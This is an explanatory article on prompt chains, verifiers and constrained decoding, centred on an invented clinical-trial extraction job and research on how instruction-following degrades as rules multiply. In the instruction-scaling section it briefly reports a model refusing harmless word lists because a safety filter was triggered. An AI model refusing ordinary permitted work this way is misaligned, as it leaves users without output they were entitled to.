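# Decomposing, chaining and verifying language model outputs when a single prompt is not enough

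## What a prompt chain and a verifier are

A prompt chain is a sequence of calls to a language model in which the output of one call becomes input to the next. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output and sometimes lists its faults. Developers use them when a single request gives a mostly correct result but the task needs a fully correct one, such as a database record or a long calculation. Both add cost and can introduce new errors, so whether they are worth using depends on how the single request fails and which errors a check can catch.

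### What happens in a single call

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A call is one request to the model, from input to finished output. A *single call* gives the model the whole task and returns the whole output. The result depends on the input and on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers.

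Most users of a language model can change only its input. *In-context prompting* means steering a model with the instructions, examples and documents in its input, without training it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, examples are among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. Documents supply facts that the training data lacked. The next call starts from the same weights, so software must send the text again. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) contrasts prompting with fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Prompting is flexible but takes time and memory at every use, while ordinary fine-tuning often fails to produce coherent changes from a single new piece of information.

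Some limits on what a prompt can do can be derived mathematically. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats an ideally trained model as a Bayesian predictor. The model starts with a prior over the tasks in its training data, and each token of the prompt shifts probability towards the tasks that fit. For any single task with a non-zero prior, some prompt will bring the model to the best possible performance. This is not guaranteed when the target is a mixture of tasks, or a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

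Genewein and colleagues illustrated this with small networks trained to predict flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the ideal predictor's belief about the bias follows a Beta(*h* + 1, *t* + 1) distribution, which has at most one peak. A run of mostly tails can prepare it for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. But no run of flips can prepare it for a coin that is equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time, because that belief needs two peaks. Changing the network's weights can prepare it for that case. These are toy experiments, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks count as new for models at commercial scale. Still, the result supports the working assumption that a prompt directs abilities the model already has and does not add missing ones.

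The *context window* is all the text that a model can refer to while it generates, including its own response. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the training data. The newer Claude models have windows of one million tokens and the older ones 200,000. Instructions, documents, images, earlier turns of a conversation and the output all take up room. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, so a model may give worse answers about a trial report when the window also holds fifty others, even if they all fit.

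A *reasoning model* writes intermediate text before it gives its answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that this reasoning is ordinary text, which the model learns in training to write in a scratchpad, with markers separating it from the final answer. OpenAI says in its developer guide that the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Developers can raise or lower the reasoning effort on most such models, but OpenAI's interface does not show them the reasoning tokens, which still occupy the context window and are billed as output. A call with a low token limit can reach that limit before any visible answer appears. This reasoning often divides a problem into steps, but they all happen inside one call, so the developer's software cannot inspect an intermediate result or stop a bad one.

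### Stages, chains and pipelines

*Decomposition* means dividing a task into smaller tasks, solving them separately and combining the results. Each smaller task is handled by a *stage*, which is one call or program with its own input, instruction and output. An *interface* is the point where one stage passes its output to the next. Decomposition does not always produce a chain. For example, twelve calls can each read a different field from the same document without depending on one another.

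A *pipeline* is a prompt chain together with its checks and its rules for retrying and stopping. The *generator* is the model call that produces the output being checked. The verifier may be a few lines of code that test whether a date is valid, or another model call that compares a claim with its source. It can run at the end of the chain or between stages. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a code check between stages a "gate".

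The same guide separates workflows, in which prewritten code sets the path, from *agents*, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. In a workflow for reading trial reports, the check always follows extraction. An agent with the same assignment might look up the trial in a public registry, return to a table it had already read, or stop after ten fields. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also describes workflows that fix the overall order of steps but let an agent work freely within a step.

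*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that use more computation on each answer, compares decompositions fixed by people with those the model makes itself. When people fix the steps, the model doesn't have to plan, results vary less between runs, and designers can add steps to counter known weaknesses, but the steps cannot adapt to an unusual input. A model that chooses its own steps can adapt them to the input, but it may skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one. When every document must yield the same twelve fields, letting the model choose the steps brings little benefit, and skipping one is a serious error.

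### Where the methods came from

Prompt chaining follows an earlier practice in crowdsourcing, where organisers had long split large jobs into small ones for many online workers. In the Find-Fix-Verify workflow, for example, some workers marked faulty passages in a text, others rewrote them and others checked the rewrites. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) applied the idea to language models, which at the time handled narrow tasks well but did badly when given several goals in one prompt. In the paper's main example, the model had to make a blunt paragraph of feedback on a colleague's presentation friendlier and add suggestions for each of three problems. A single call produced a mostly impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three. The chain split the feedback into separate problems, generated suggestions for each, and then composed a paragraph from the results.

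Wu and colleagues had 20 people do a writing task both with a chain and with an ordinary prompt box, using the same model. The chain gave the better result about 82% of the time. Participants could edit the chain's intermediate results, so this figure is a poor guide to how well a chain works unattended.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in a prompt show worked steps, often failed on problems harder than the examples. To address this, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model first list easier subproblems and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words after seeing examples with only two and three words. On lists of twelve words, chain-of-thought prompting was right 31.8% of the time and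 least-to-most prompting 74.0%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model combined the results of its steps, dropping or duplicating a letter as it added it to the string so far, rather than when it identified the letters.

Sometimes a single step is too hard. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Decomposed Prompting* that a version of GPT-3 struggled to pick out, say, the third letter of a word, however the larger task was arranged. In their system, a model given a "decomposer" prompt writes the next sub-question and names a handler for it. A controlling program sends the question to that handler, records the answer and returns to the decomposer. A handler can be another prompt, a trained model or ordinary code such as a search engine. Khot and colleagues compared handlers to functions in a software library, which a programmer can debug and replace one at a time. On two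 sets of mathematics problems, a step that only repaired the formatting of answers raised scores by 14 to 17 percentage points, so a good part of the apparent failure at mathematics was due to formatting.

Verifiers came out of work on school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed that one wrong step spoils a solution and that a model writing from left to right had no way to correct it. Reasoning models, which can consider alternatives before they answer, have weakened that premise. The researchers trained a generator briefly on about 7,500 problems, sampled 100 solutions to each and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions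 and returned the one with the highest estimate. The gain roughly matched that from a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Two faults in this design recur in later verifiers. First, solutions were labelled correct in the training data if they reached the right number, even if their reasoning was flawed. Second, with the smaller of the two main models, accuracy rose as the number of candidate solutions increased to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Their verifier ranked solutions, but most pipelines need a yes or no, which they can get by setting a minimum score.

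The models in these four studies are long out of date, and advice on chaining has changed as newer models have replaced them. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Chain prompts*, recommended splitting complex work into subtasks. The company's current guide leaves most multistep reasoning to the model and recommends explicit chains only when a developer needs to inspect intermediate outputs or enforce a particular structure.

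### High fidelity and the trial-report example

An output has *high fidelity* here if all of it is correct, in form and in content, and any error is detectable. Form covers what a program can check without the source, such as whether every field is present and whether numeric fields contain numbers. Content is correct if it agrees with the source. An error is detectable if the output includes enough information for a person or program to find it, such as the sentence a value came from. Without that information, the only way to find a wrong value is to do the work again.

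This is a demanding standard for an ordinary job. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,600 prompts that programmers had built into software on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Typically the task stays the same while the documents change. Information extraction is among the four most common tasks. The prompts contain 2.28 constraints on average, and nearly 14% contain five or more. The sample excludes private company code, which may differ.

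The running example is a job of that type, and it and all its numbers are invented. A research group has 1,000 reports of clinical trials and wants one record from each, with twelve fields:

- registration number, medical condition, drug, daily dose and comparison treatment
- number of participants assigned to the drug, and number assigned to the comparison
- main outcome, and the time at which the trial measured it
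- estimated effect, and its 95% confidence interval
- number of serious adverse events among those who took the drug

A record counts as correct only if all twelve fields are right, because the group will pool the trials in a statistical analysis and a wrong dose or effect would distort it. *Item accuracy* is the share of individual fields that are right. *Record accuracy* is the share of records with no wrong fields, so it is usually lower.

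The simplest pipeline for the job has four parts:

```
trial report
     |
     v
  EXTRACT  <------------------------------+
     |                                    |
     v                                    |
   CHECK -- 1st or 2nd rejection -----> RETRY
     |
     +----- 3rd rejection ------------> PERSON
     |
 accepted
     |
     v
 database
```

One model call reads the report and fills in the record, and a program then checks the record. Suppose the report gives a hazard ratio (a measure of relative risk) of 0.82 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96, and the model writes 0.28. The estimate lies outside its interval, so the program rejects the record and sends it back with a description of the fault. After a third rejection, a member of the group receives the report, the last record and the list of faults, and fills in the fields by hand.

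Suppose the trial assigned 204 people to the drug and analysed 188 of them, and the model enters 188 as the number assigned. This program accepts the wrong value because it is a plausible whole number that appears in the report.

Two rates describe how well a verifier separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 first extractions are correct. The check accepts 760 of these, a true acceptance rate of 95%, and rejects the other 40 because a rule is too strict for an unusual report. It also accepts 50 of the 200 wrong records, a false acceptance rate of 25%. Of the 810 accepted records, 760 are correct, or 93.8%. The *verifier gain* is the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without the verifier,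 here 13.8 percentage points. The 190 rejected records, including the 40 correct ones, go back for a retry. The 50 wrong records that passed are already in the database, and no later step in this pipeline checks them again.

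## Measuring how a single prompt fails

A pipeline is worth building only if a single call fails often enough to matter, and the steps to add depend on how the call fails. The research group can measure the rate and types of failure before it builds anything. It writes down what counts as correct, labels a sample of reports by hand, runs the best single call on them several times and sorts the errors by type.

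### Setting up the test

Each field needs a written rule for which answers are correct. For the number of participants assigned to the drug, the count at randomisation is correct and the count of those analysed is wrong. For the daily dose, the rule has to specify whether "20 mg twice daily" matches "40 mg". Each rule also has to cover reports that do not give the value. Members of the group then fill in the twelve fields for 200 reports drawn at random from the 1,000, without seeing the model's answers, which could sway them.

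A fair test of a single prompt needs clear definitions, an example or two and a high enough output limit, because a low limit can make a model look worse at following instructions than it is. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with up to twelve constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 output tokens and second with a limit of 16,384.

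The same input can produce different outputs, so the group runs each report five times. Some reports will fail every time, and a retry can help only with those that fail occasionally. Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each prompt. If the attempts had failed independently, the share of prompts with at least one fully correct answer would have risen by 51 to 54 percentage points at its peak. It rose by 22 to 24 points because the models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

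Suppose one run gets 164 of the 200 records right. Record accuracy is 82%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from 76% to 87%. With 50 reports and the same share correct, it would run from 69% to 90%. Five runs over the 200 reports produce 1,000 records, but these are not independent observations, because the same hard reports recur in every run. A simple correction is to calculate the share of correct runs for each report and treat those 200 shares as the data. The 2,400 fields in a run are not independent either, because fields from the same report tend to fail together. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites Miller's finding that accounting for such links between test questions can make standard errors up to three times larger.

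A higher accuracy target takes more data to confirm. If the true record accuracy were 99%, a run of 299 records without an error would occur just under 5% of the time. The group therefore needs about 300 records with no errors before it can say with 95% confidence that it has reached 99%.

### From fields to whole records

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, give exact definitions of the two measures. Take *m* records with *n* items each, and let s(i, j) be 1 if item *j* of record *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong:

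```
item accuracy   = (1 / mn) × sum of s(i, j) over all records and items

record accuracy = (1 / m) × sum over records of
                  s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × ... × s(i, n)
```

A record is correct only when every field in it is right. If errors are independent and each field is right with probability *p*, the expected accuracy for records with *n* fields is *p* to the power *n*. Twelve fields at 98% give 0.98^12, or about 78%. To reach 99% record accuracy, each field must be right with probability 0.99^(1/12), or about 99.92%, so the error rate per field has to fall from 2% to about 0.08%, a factor of about 24.

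Real errors are rarely independent. An item accuracy of 98% means 48 of the sample's 2,400 fields are wrong. Record accuracy would be 98% if those errors filled four of the 200 records completely, and 76% if each fell in a different record. Independent errors would give a result close to 76%, so clustering usually makes record accuracy higher than the formula predicts.

Suppose that in twelve reports the model enters the number of people analysed instead of the number assigned, for both the drug and the comparison. That accounts for 24 wrong fields, and the other 24 are in 24 other reports, one in each. In total, 36 records are wrong, which gives the 82% above. A clearer definition of "assigned" might correct twelve records at once and raise record accuracy to 88%.

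Vasileva measured how strongly failures cluster within a response. Across 601 pairs of constraint types, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means the two always fail together. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an essay with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number.

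Mixing easy and hard cases also makes failures cluster. With eight constraints, the 15 models together met 41% of the individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7% of answers. If failures were independent, less than 0.1% of answers (0.41 to the eighth power) would meet all eight. The actual rate was probably higher because a few strong models produced most of the fully correct answers. A sample that mixes clearly written reports with badly scanned ones would show the same clustering.

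The formula can also overestimate success. Harada and colleagues predicted the success rate on ten instructions given together by multiplying the success rates of the same instructions given one at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.34 on average. The error fell to 0.02 when they used rates measured with all ten instructions present. The group should therefore measure each field's accuracy in the full task.

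An average over fields can hide one that is usually wrong. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, models wrote code under six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the rules on average. If every rule were equally hard, it would have followed all six 26% of the time, but it did so only 1% of the time. Much of the shortfall came from a limit of 79 characters per line, which the model followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five.

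### How many instructions a single call can carry

Harada and colleagues built their main test, ManyIFEval, from 216 writing tasks. They added one to ten compatible instructions to each task, such as an exact number of bullet points or a forbidden word, and a program checked whether the output followed each one. GPT-4o's record accuracy fell from 94% with one instruction to 21% with ten, while its item accuracy fell only to 85%. The record accuracy of the reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, fell from 100% to 78%, and its item accuracy with ten instructions was 98%.

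Measured accuracy depended heavily on the method of checking. As the number of instructions rose from five to ten, record accuracy fell from 0.574 to 0.213 when checked by the program, but only from 0.815 to 0.657 when judged by GPT-4o. Relying on the judge would have hidden most of the decline, so it is better to use code for any rule that code can check.

About 50 tasks for each number of instructions gave stable estimates. A statistical model fitted on prompts with up to nine instructions predicted accuracy at ten to within 0.03 on average, but one fitted on prompts with up to five was off by 0.15. A pilot with five fields is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on a record with twelve.

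Researchers first studied larger numbers of instructions by using simpler ones. In the IFScale test, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500. According to Kutomanov's review, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. Most errors at high word counts were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than those near the start.

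That limit has since risen considerably. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, reran the test in 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750. The rerun also found new kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some lists because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned little or no report.

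These accuracies are per item, so 99% on 5,000 words still leaves 50 missing. The limit is much lower when the rules are mixed and the output must follow all of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present. They set the word count range, the first word, the closing sentence and the number of paragraphs, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that broke none.

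| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 120 and 160 rules, every model scored zero. The decline is too steep to come only from having more rules to break. If errors are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's result at ten rules implies about 99.4% accuracy per rule. At that rate, 77% of its essays with 40 rules would be perfect, but only 24% were. The added rules concerned single words and were easier than the five fixed ones, so the average rule did not get harder. The models followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew.

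Eliav also presented the rules as markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message. The best format and placement varied by model. The largest format effect occurred only in Gemini Flash, whose compliance with 40 rules was 18 points lower when they were written as prose than when they were in plain text.

The limit is in the thousands in one test and in the dozens in another partly because the tests use different kinds of rules. A model can satisfy some of Vasileva's 36 constraint types at one point in the text, for example by using a required word. Accuracy on these fell little as constraints accumulated. It fell fastest on constraints that a model must track throughout the answer, such as keeping every word within a range of lengths. With seven constraints, GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, met all of them in fewer than half of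 its answers. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer. Some of the constraints, such as writing without a particular letter, are harder than most rules in business software. In the trial reports, copying a registration number is probably closer to using a required word, while keeping the two treatment groups apart across several numbers takes more tracking.

In *Instruction Capacity*, published in October 2026, Kutomanov tried to make the load uniform by giving GPT-4o mini rules that each required replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. Over 2,958 requests, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct. When every word needed replacing, it could follow 18 or 19.

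*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), a follow-up published a month later, cast doubt on those figures. Kutomanov found that the variation in difficulty between requests changes with the load, so the estimated limit at 95% accuracy depended heavily on which load the calculation assumed. He therefore switched to the number of rules at which only half of the replacements are right. That number is 36 for GPT-4o mini and ranges from 10 to 36 across the seven models in the study. The earlier figure of 37 or 38 is therefore not a safe limit for a prompt that needs 95% accuracy.

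The follow-up also found that models sometimes replaced words that no rule mentioned, an error the first study had not counted. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed the October data and found that 66% of the answers with altered background words had every required replacement right. That analysis covered only answers with their line structure intact, but in general a test should also check that the model left unchanged what it was supposed to leave alone.

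Newer models than these are already in use, and their limits will differ. The studies are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what a group will find.

### Long executions and errors that breed errors

Some tasks require many steps, each of which depends on the last. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models could carry out such a task when they did not have to plan it. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, so any errors came from execution.

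All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. These models answered without writing out their reasoning.

If every step succeeded with the same probability *p*, a run of *t* steps would succeed with probability *p* to the power *t*, and the success rate would fall to *s* after ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) steps. It would fall to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in step accuracy can thus greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. In the experiment, however, accuracy per step fell as the runs went on.

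Sinha and colleagues considered two causes, the growing length of the context and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size therefore largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier errors.

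In this test, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning makes models aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the context no longer contains the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn from scratch.

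Reasoning also extended what a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words a model could look up and add at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models handled no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The task is artificial, and a few lines of code would do the sum perfectly, but reasoning removes an old limit on how many simple steps one call can carry out.

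Reasoning models may not be immune to past errors. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20%, and new attempts repeated the structure of the old mistakes. Outside feedback did not remove the effect. A failed attempt at the same problem may be more misleading than a wrong total from an earlier turn, which could explain the difference from the running-sum test.

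The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter that rose by one each turn but failed at the running sum, which required a lookup and two-digit addition. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a study of chains of calls to software tools, Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps. According to the same study, testing only short chains can miss knock-on errors, because an error on the last step has no later steps to affect. One Llama model seemed to make no knock-on errors in four-step chains, but they appeared in six-step chains.

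Performance on a long task can fall in sudden large drops rather than gradually. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models over repeated rounds of document editing. Between 80 and 98% of the total damage came from rounds in which the score fell by ten points or more, while other rounds were nearly perfect. Stronger models such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had these failures later and less often. An average error rate per step would hide this pattern, so testers should look at individual runs.

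### Sorting the errors

Format errors are the best place to start, because they can make a right answer look wrong. Eliav's software flagged 72 responses with large repeated passages. Of these, 43 contained a complete essay that followed the rules, along with leaked planning text or a duplicate of the essay. The other 29 never reached a valid ending. For the trial reports, a member of the group can read the raw output to check whether it contains the right values in a form the program could not use. If an answer is missing or unfinished, the token limit is worth checking.

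An omission is a field left blank even though the report gives the value, or an instruction that the model doesn't follow. Long outputs make omissions more likely. Kutomanov's second review cites a test in which GPT-4o translated programs from one language to another. It left out substantial parts of 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and 47.4% of those about 700 lines long.

Wrong content is a value that is present and readable but disagrees with the report. The group can ask the model for that field alone, using the same definition and document. If the model gets it right, the other fields were interfering. If it makes the same mistake in all five runs, the definition may be unclear or the passage too hard for the model. Answers that change from run to run suggest the model is switching between readings.

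Drift is a fall in accuracy as an output or conversation grows. It is unlikely in a record of twelve short fields but could appear if the group put fifty reports into one conversation. To detect it, the group could compare accuracy on the same report when it comes first and when it comes last. If accuracy falls, they could replace the earlier records with correct ones, as Sinha and colleagues did. If accuracy then recovers, errors in the earlier records caused the drop. If it stays low, the length of the conversation is the more likely cause.

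The group should rank its repairs by the number of records they would correct. Confusion over participant numbers causes half of the wrong fields in the example but only a third of the wrong records. The remedies below are starting points, and the group can use the same labelled sample to check whether each one works.

| Failure | Sign in the trial-report job | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
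| Omitted instruction | A field is blank although the report gives the value | Repeat the missed instruction at the end of the prompt |
| Broken format | The values are right but the program cannot read them | Enforce the schema while the model writes |
| Unfinished answer | The record stops early or never appears | Raise the output limit |
| Wrong content in every run | The model always enters 188 analysed instead of 204 assigned | Define the field more precisely and add an example of the confusion |
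| Wrong content only in the full task | The model gets the field right when asked for it alone | Give that field its own call |
| Wrong content in some runs | The value changes from run to run | Compare several runs and check disagreements against the report |
| Drift | Later records in a long conversation contain more errors | Start a new call for each report |

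## Repairs that keep the task in one call

The group tries to repair the existing call before adding a stage. It changes one thing at a time and reruns the labelled sample after each change, because fixing one field can cause errors in another.

### Conflicts, examples and repetition

Removing contradictory instructions adds no steps to the task. Suppose one instruction is to give the daily dose in milligrams and another is to copy every value exactly as it appears in the report. If the report lists "20 mg twice daily", no answer can satisfy both, and the conflict may not be visible in the output. In *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of prompts with deliberate conflicts, models were often good at detecting the conflicts but usually did not mention them in their answers. Before using the prompt on any reports, the group can therefore ask a model, in a separate request, to list any conflicting instructions.

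Some instructions are compatible but hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating a word. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call this a soft conflict. To score a prompt, they gave a model each pair of the prompt's instructions alone, sampled several answers and counted those that broke at least one of the two. They then divided the total for all pairs by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, and prompts with higher scores had lower compliance.

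Elder and colleagues take this as a partial explanation of why compliance falls as instructions multiply. But each instruction belongs to one pair in a list of two and to nine pairs in a list of ten. After correcting for the number of pairs, the average is 0.24 for two instructions and 0.23 for ten, so the typical pair was no harder in the longer prompts. The score is more useful for comparing two versions of a prompt with the same number of rules.

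Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding* that examples helped models keep to the expected answer pattern but did little for their reasoning. An example may still help when a model confuses participants assigned with participants analysed, because that error is partly about definitions. The group can add a passage in which a trial assigned 204 people and analysed 188, with 204 as the answer.

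Repeating the requirements at the end of the input helps most when they are otherwise far from the answer. Kutomanov's review describes a 2024 test in which users added requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. For the trial reports, the equivalent is placing the field definitions after the report, or both before and after it.

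A general reminder to follow the instructions appears to help less than restating each field's rule. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule together with another task, such as several arithmetic problems. Compliance with the rule fell from between 86 and 89% to as little as 67%. When the prompt announced the rule at the top and ended with a reminder to follow it, compliance was between 90 and 100%. However, those prompts also left out a writing task that the others contained, so the comparison overstates the reminder's effect. In a separate experiment with up to five rules, where the reminder was the only difference, it raised full compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average and sometimes lowered it. Those figures are rough because each condition had only ten prompts.

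Even repeating the whole prompt can help. Most language models process text from left to right, so they process the start of a prompt without the context of what follows. If the prompt is repeated, they can process the second copy with all of the first as context. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared single and doubled prompts on seven models. With reasoning off, doubling significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it in none. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. When the models were asked to think step by step, 22 of 28 tests showed no significant difference, perhaps because such reasoning often begins by restating the question. Repeating a prompt that contains a long trial report doubles an already long input, so the group would try it only on a model without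 reasoning.

### More reasoning

On a model with adjustable reasoning, the group can raise the effort setting. Writing a target length into the prompt is a poor substitute. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a set of school arithmetic problems. The model used an average of 433 reasoning tokens per problem when asked to use 256, and 735 when asked to use 1,024. Accuracy stayed close to 90% at every target, which suggests the model already reasoned for as long as these problems required.

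The output limit has to rise with the effort setting. When Verma allowed the same model 256 tokens in total, the reasoning used all of them and accuracy was 8.4%. The group should also compare accuracy before and after the change, since the extra tokens may not improve it.

### How constrained decoding works

The group's program must be able to read each record. A common choice is JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A *schema* lists the fields a record must have and the type of value each can hold. The group can ask for JSON that fits the schema in the prompt, or use software to enforce the schema through *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the schema as the model generates its output.

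The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that define every permitted text. For a record with only two fields, it might look like this:

```
Schema
  assigned:    a whole number
  comparison:  "placebo" or "drug"

Grammar
  RECORD  =  {"assigned": NUMBER, "comparison": CHOICE}
  NUMBER  =  one or more digits
  CHOICE  =  "placebo" or "drug"
```

As the model writes, the software keeps track of its position in the grammar and works out what can come next.

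| Text so far | Permitted continuation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{"assigned": ` | A digit |
| `{"assigned": 204` | Another digit or a comma |
| `{"assigned": 204, "comparison": "` | `placebo` or `drug` |
| The complete record | The end of the output |

At each position the network still computes a probability for every token. The software sets the forbidden ones to zero, a step called masking, and divides the rest by their total so that they again add up to 1. The model's next token then comes from what remains. Suppose the model has written `{"assigned": ` and, for simplicity, that each number is a single token:

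| Next token | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| `204` | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| `188` | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A quotation mark | 0.30 | 0 |
| `about` | 0.10 | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.60, so the probability of 204 rises from 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The probability of 188 rises too, because it is also a whole number. The finished record will have the right fields and types unless the output limit cuts it short, but the schema does not guarantee that the value is true or that it belongs in that field.

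Nguyen and colleagues generalise this calculation. Let *Z* be the total probability of the permitted tokens at a given step, which is at most 1. The probability of the complete correct answer under masking is its original probability divided by the product of the *Z* values across all steps. Masking therefore never lowers this probability. The proof assumes that the prompt, the required format and any preceding reasoning stay the same, and that the schema permits the correct answer.

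A schema that doesn't allow missing values can easily force a model to invent them. Suppose a report never gives the number of serious adverse events, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to an answer that begins "not reported". If the schema requires a number, the mask removes that answer and the remaining 0.05 is rescaled to 1, so the model invents a count. To prevent this, the schema should let each field contain `null`, JSON's marker for a missing value.

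Tighter limits can improve content as well as form. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a task that required joining the last letters of names, allowing only answers with the right number of letters. The gains, up to 17.4%, were more consistent than those from enforcing JSON alone. In the trial records, the group could restrict a registration number to the registry's pattern of letters and digits. It can then use a program after the call to check rules that compare several values.

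In Verma's tests, enforcement slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The delay depends on the software and the schema, so developers who run open models should measure it on their own systems.

### Valid records with wrong values

The errors that enforcement can repair are clearest in small models. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Enforcement raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. Two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text without enforcement and as correct numbers with it.

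Errors of meaning remained after the schema was enforced. One task required a function call to search the web and another to send an email, but the smallest model produced only the search. This output was valid because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model produced both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Still, average content accuracy rose with enforcement for every model that had made mistakes without it. The tasks included extracting fields from documents, so this evidence is closer to the trial-report job than most of the evidence on this question.

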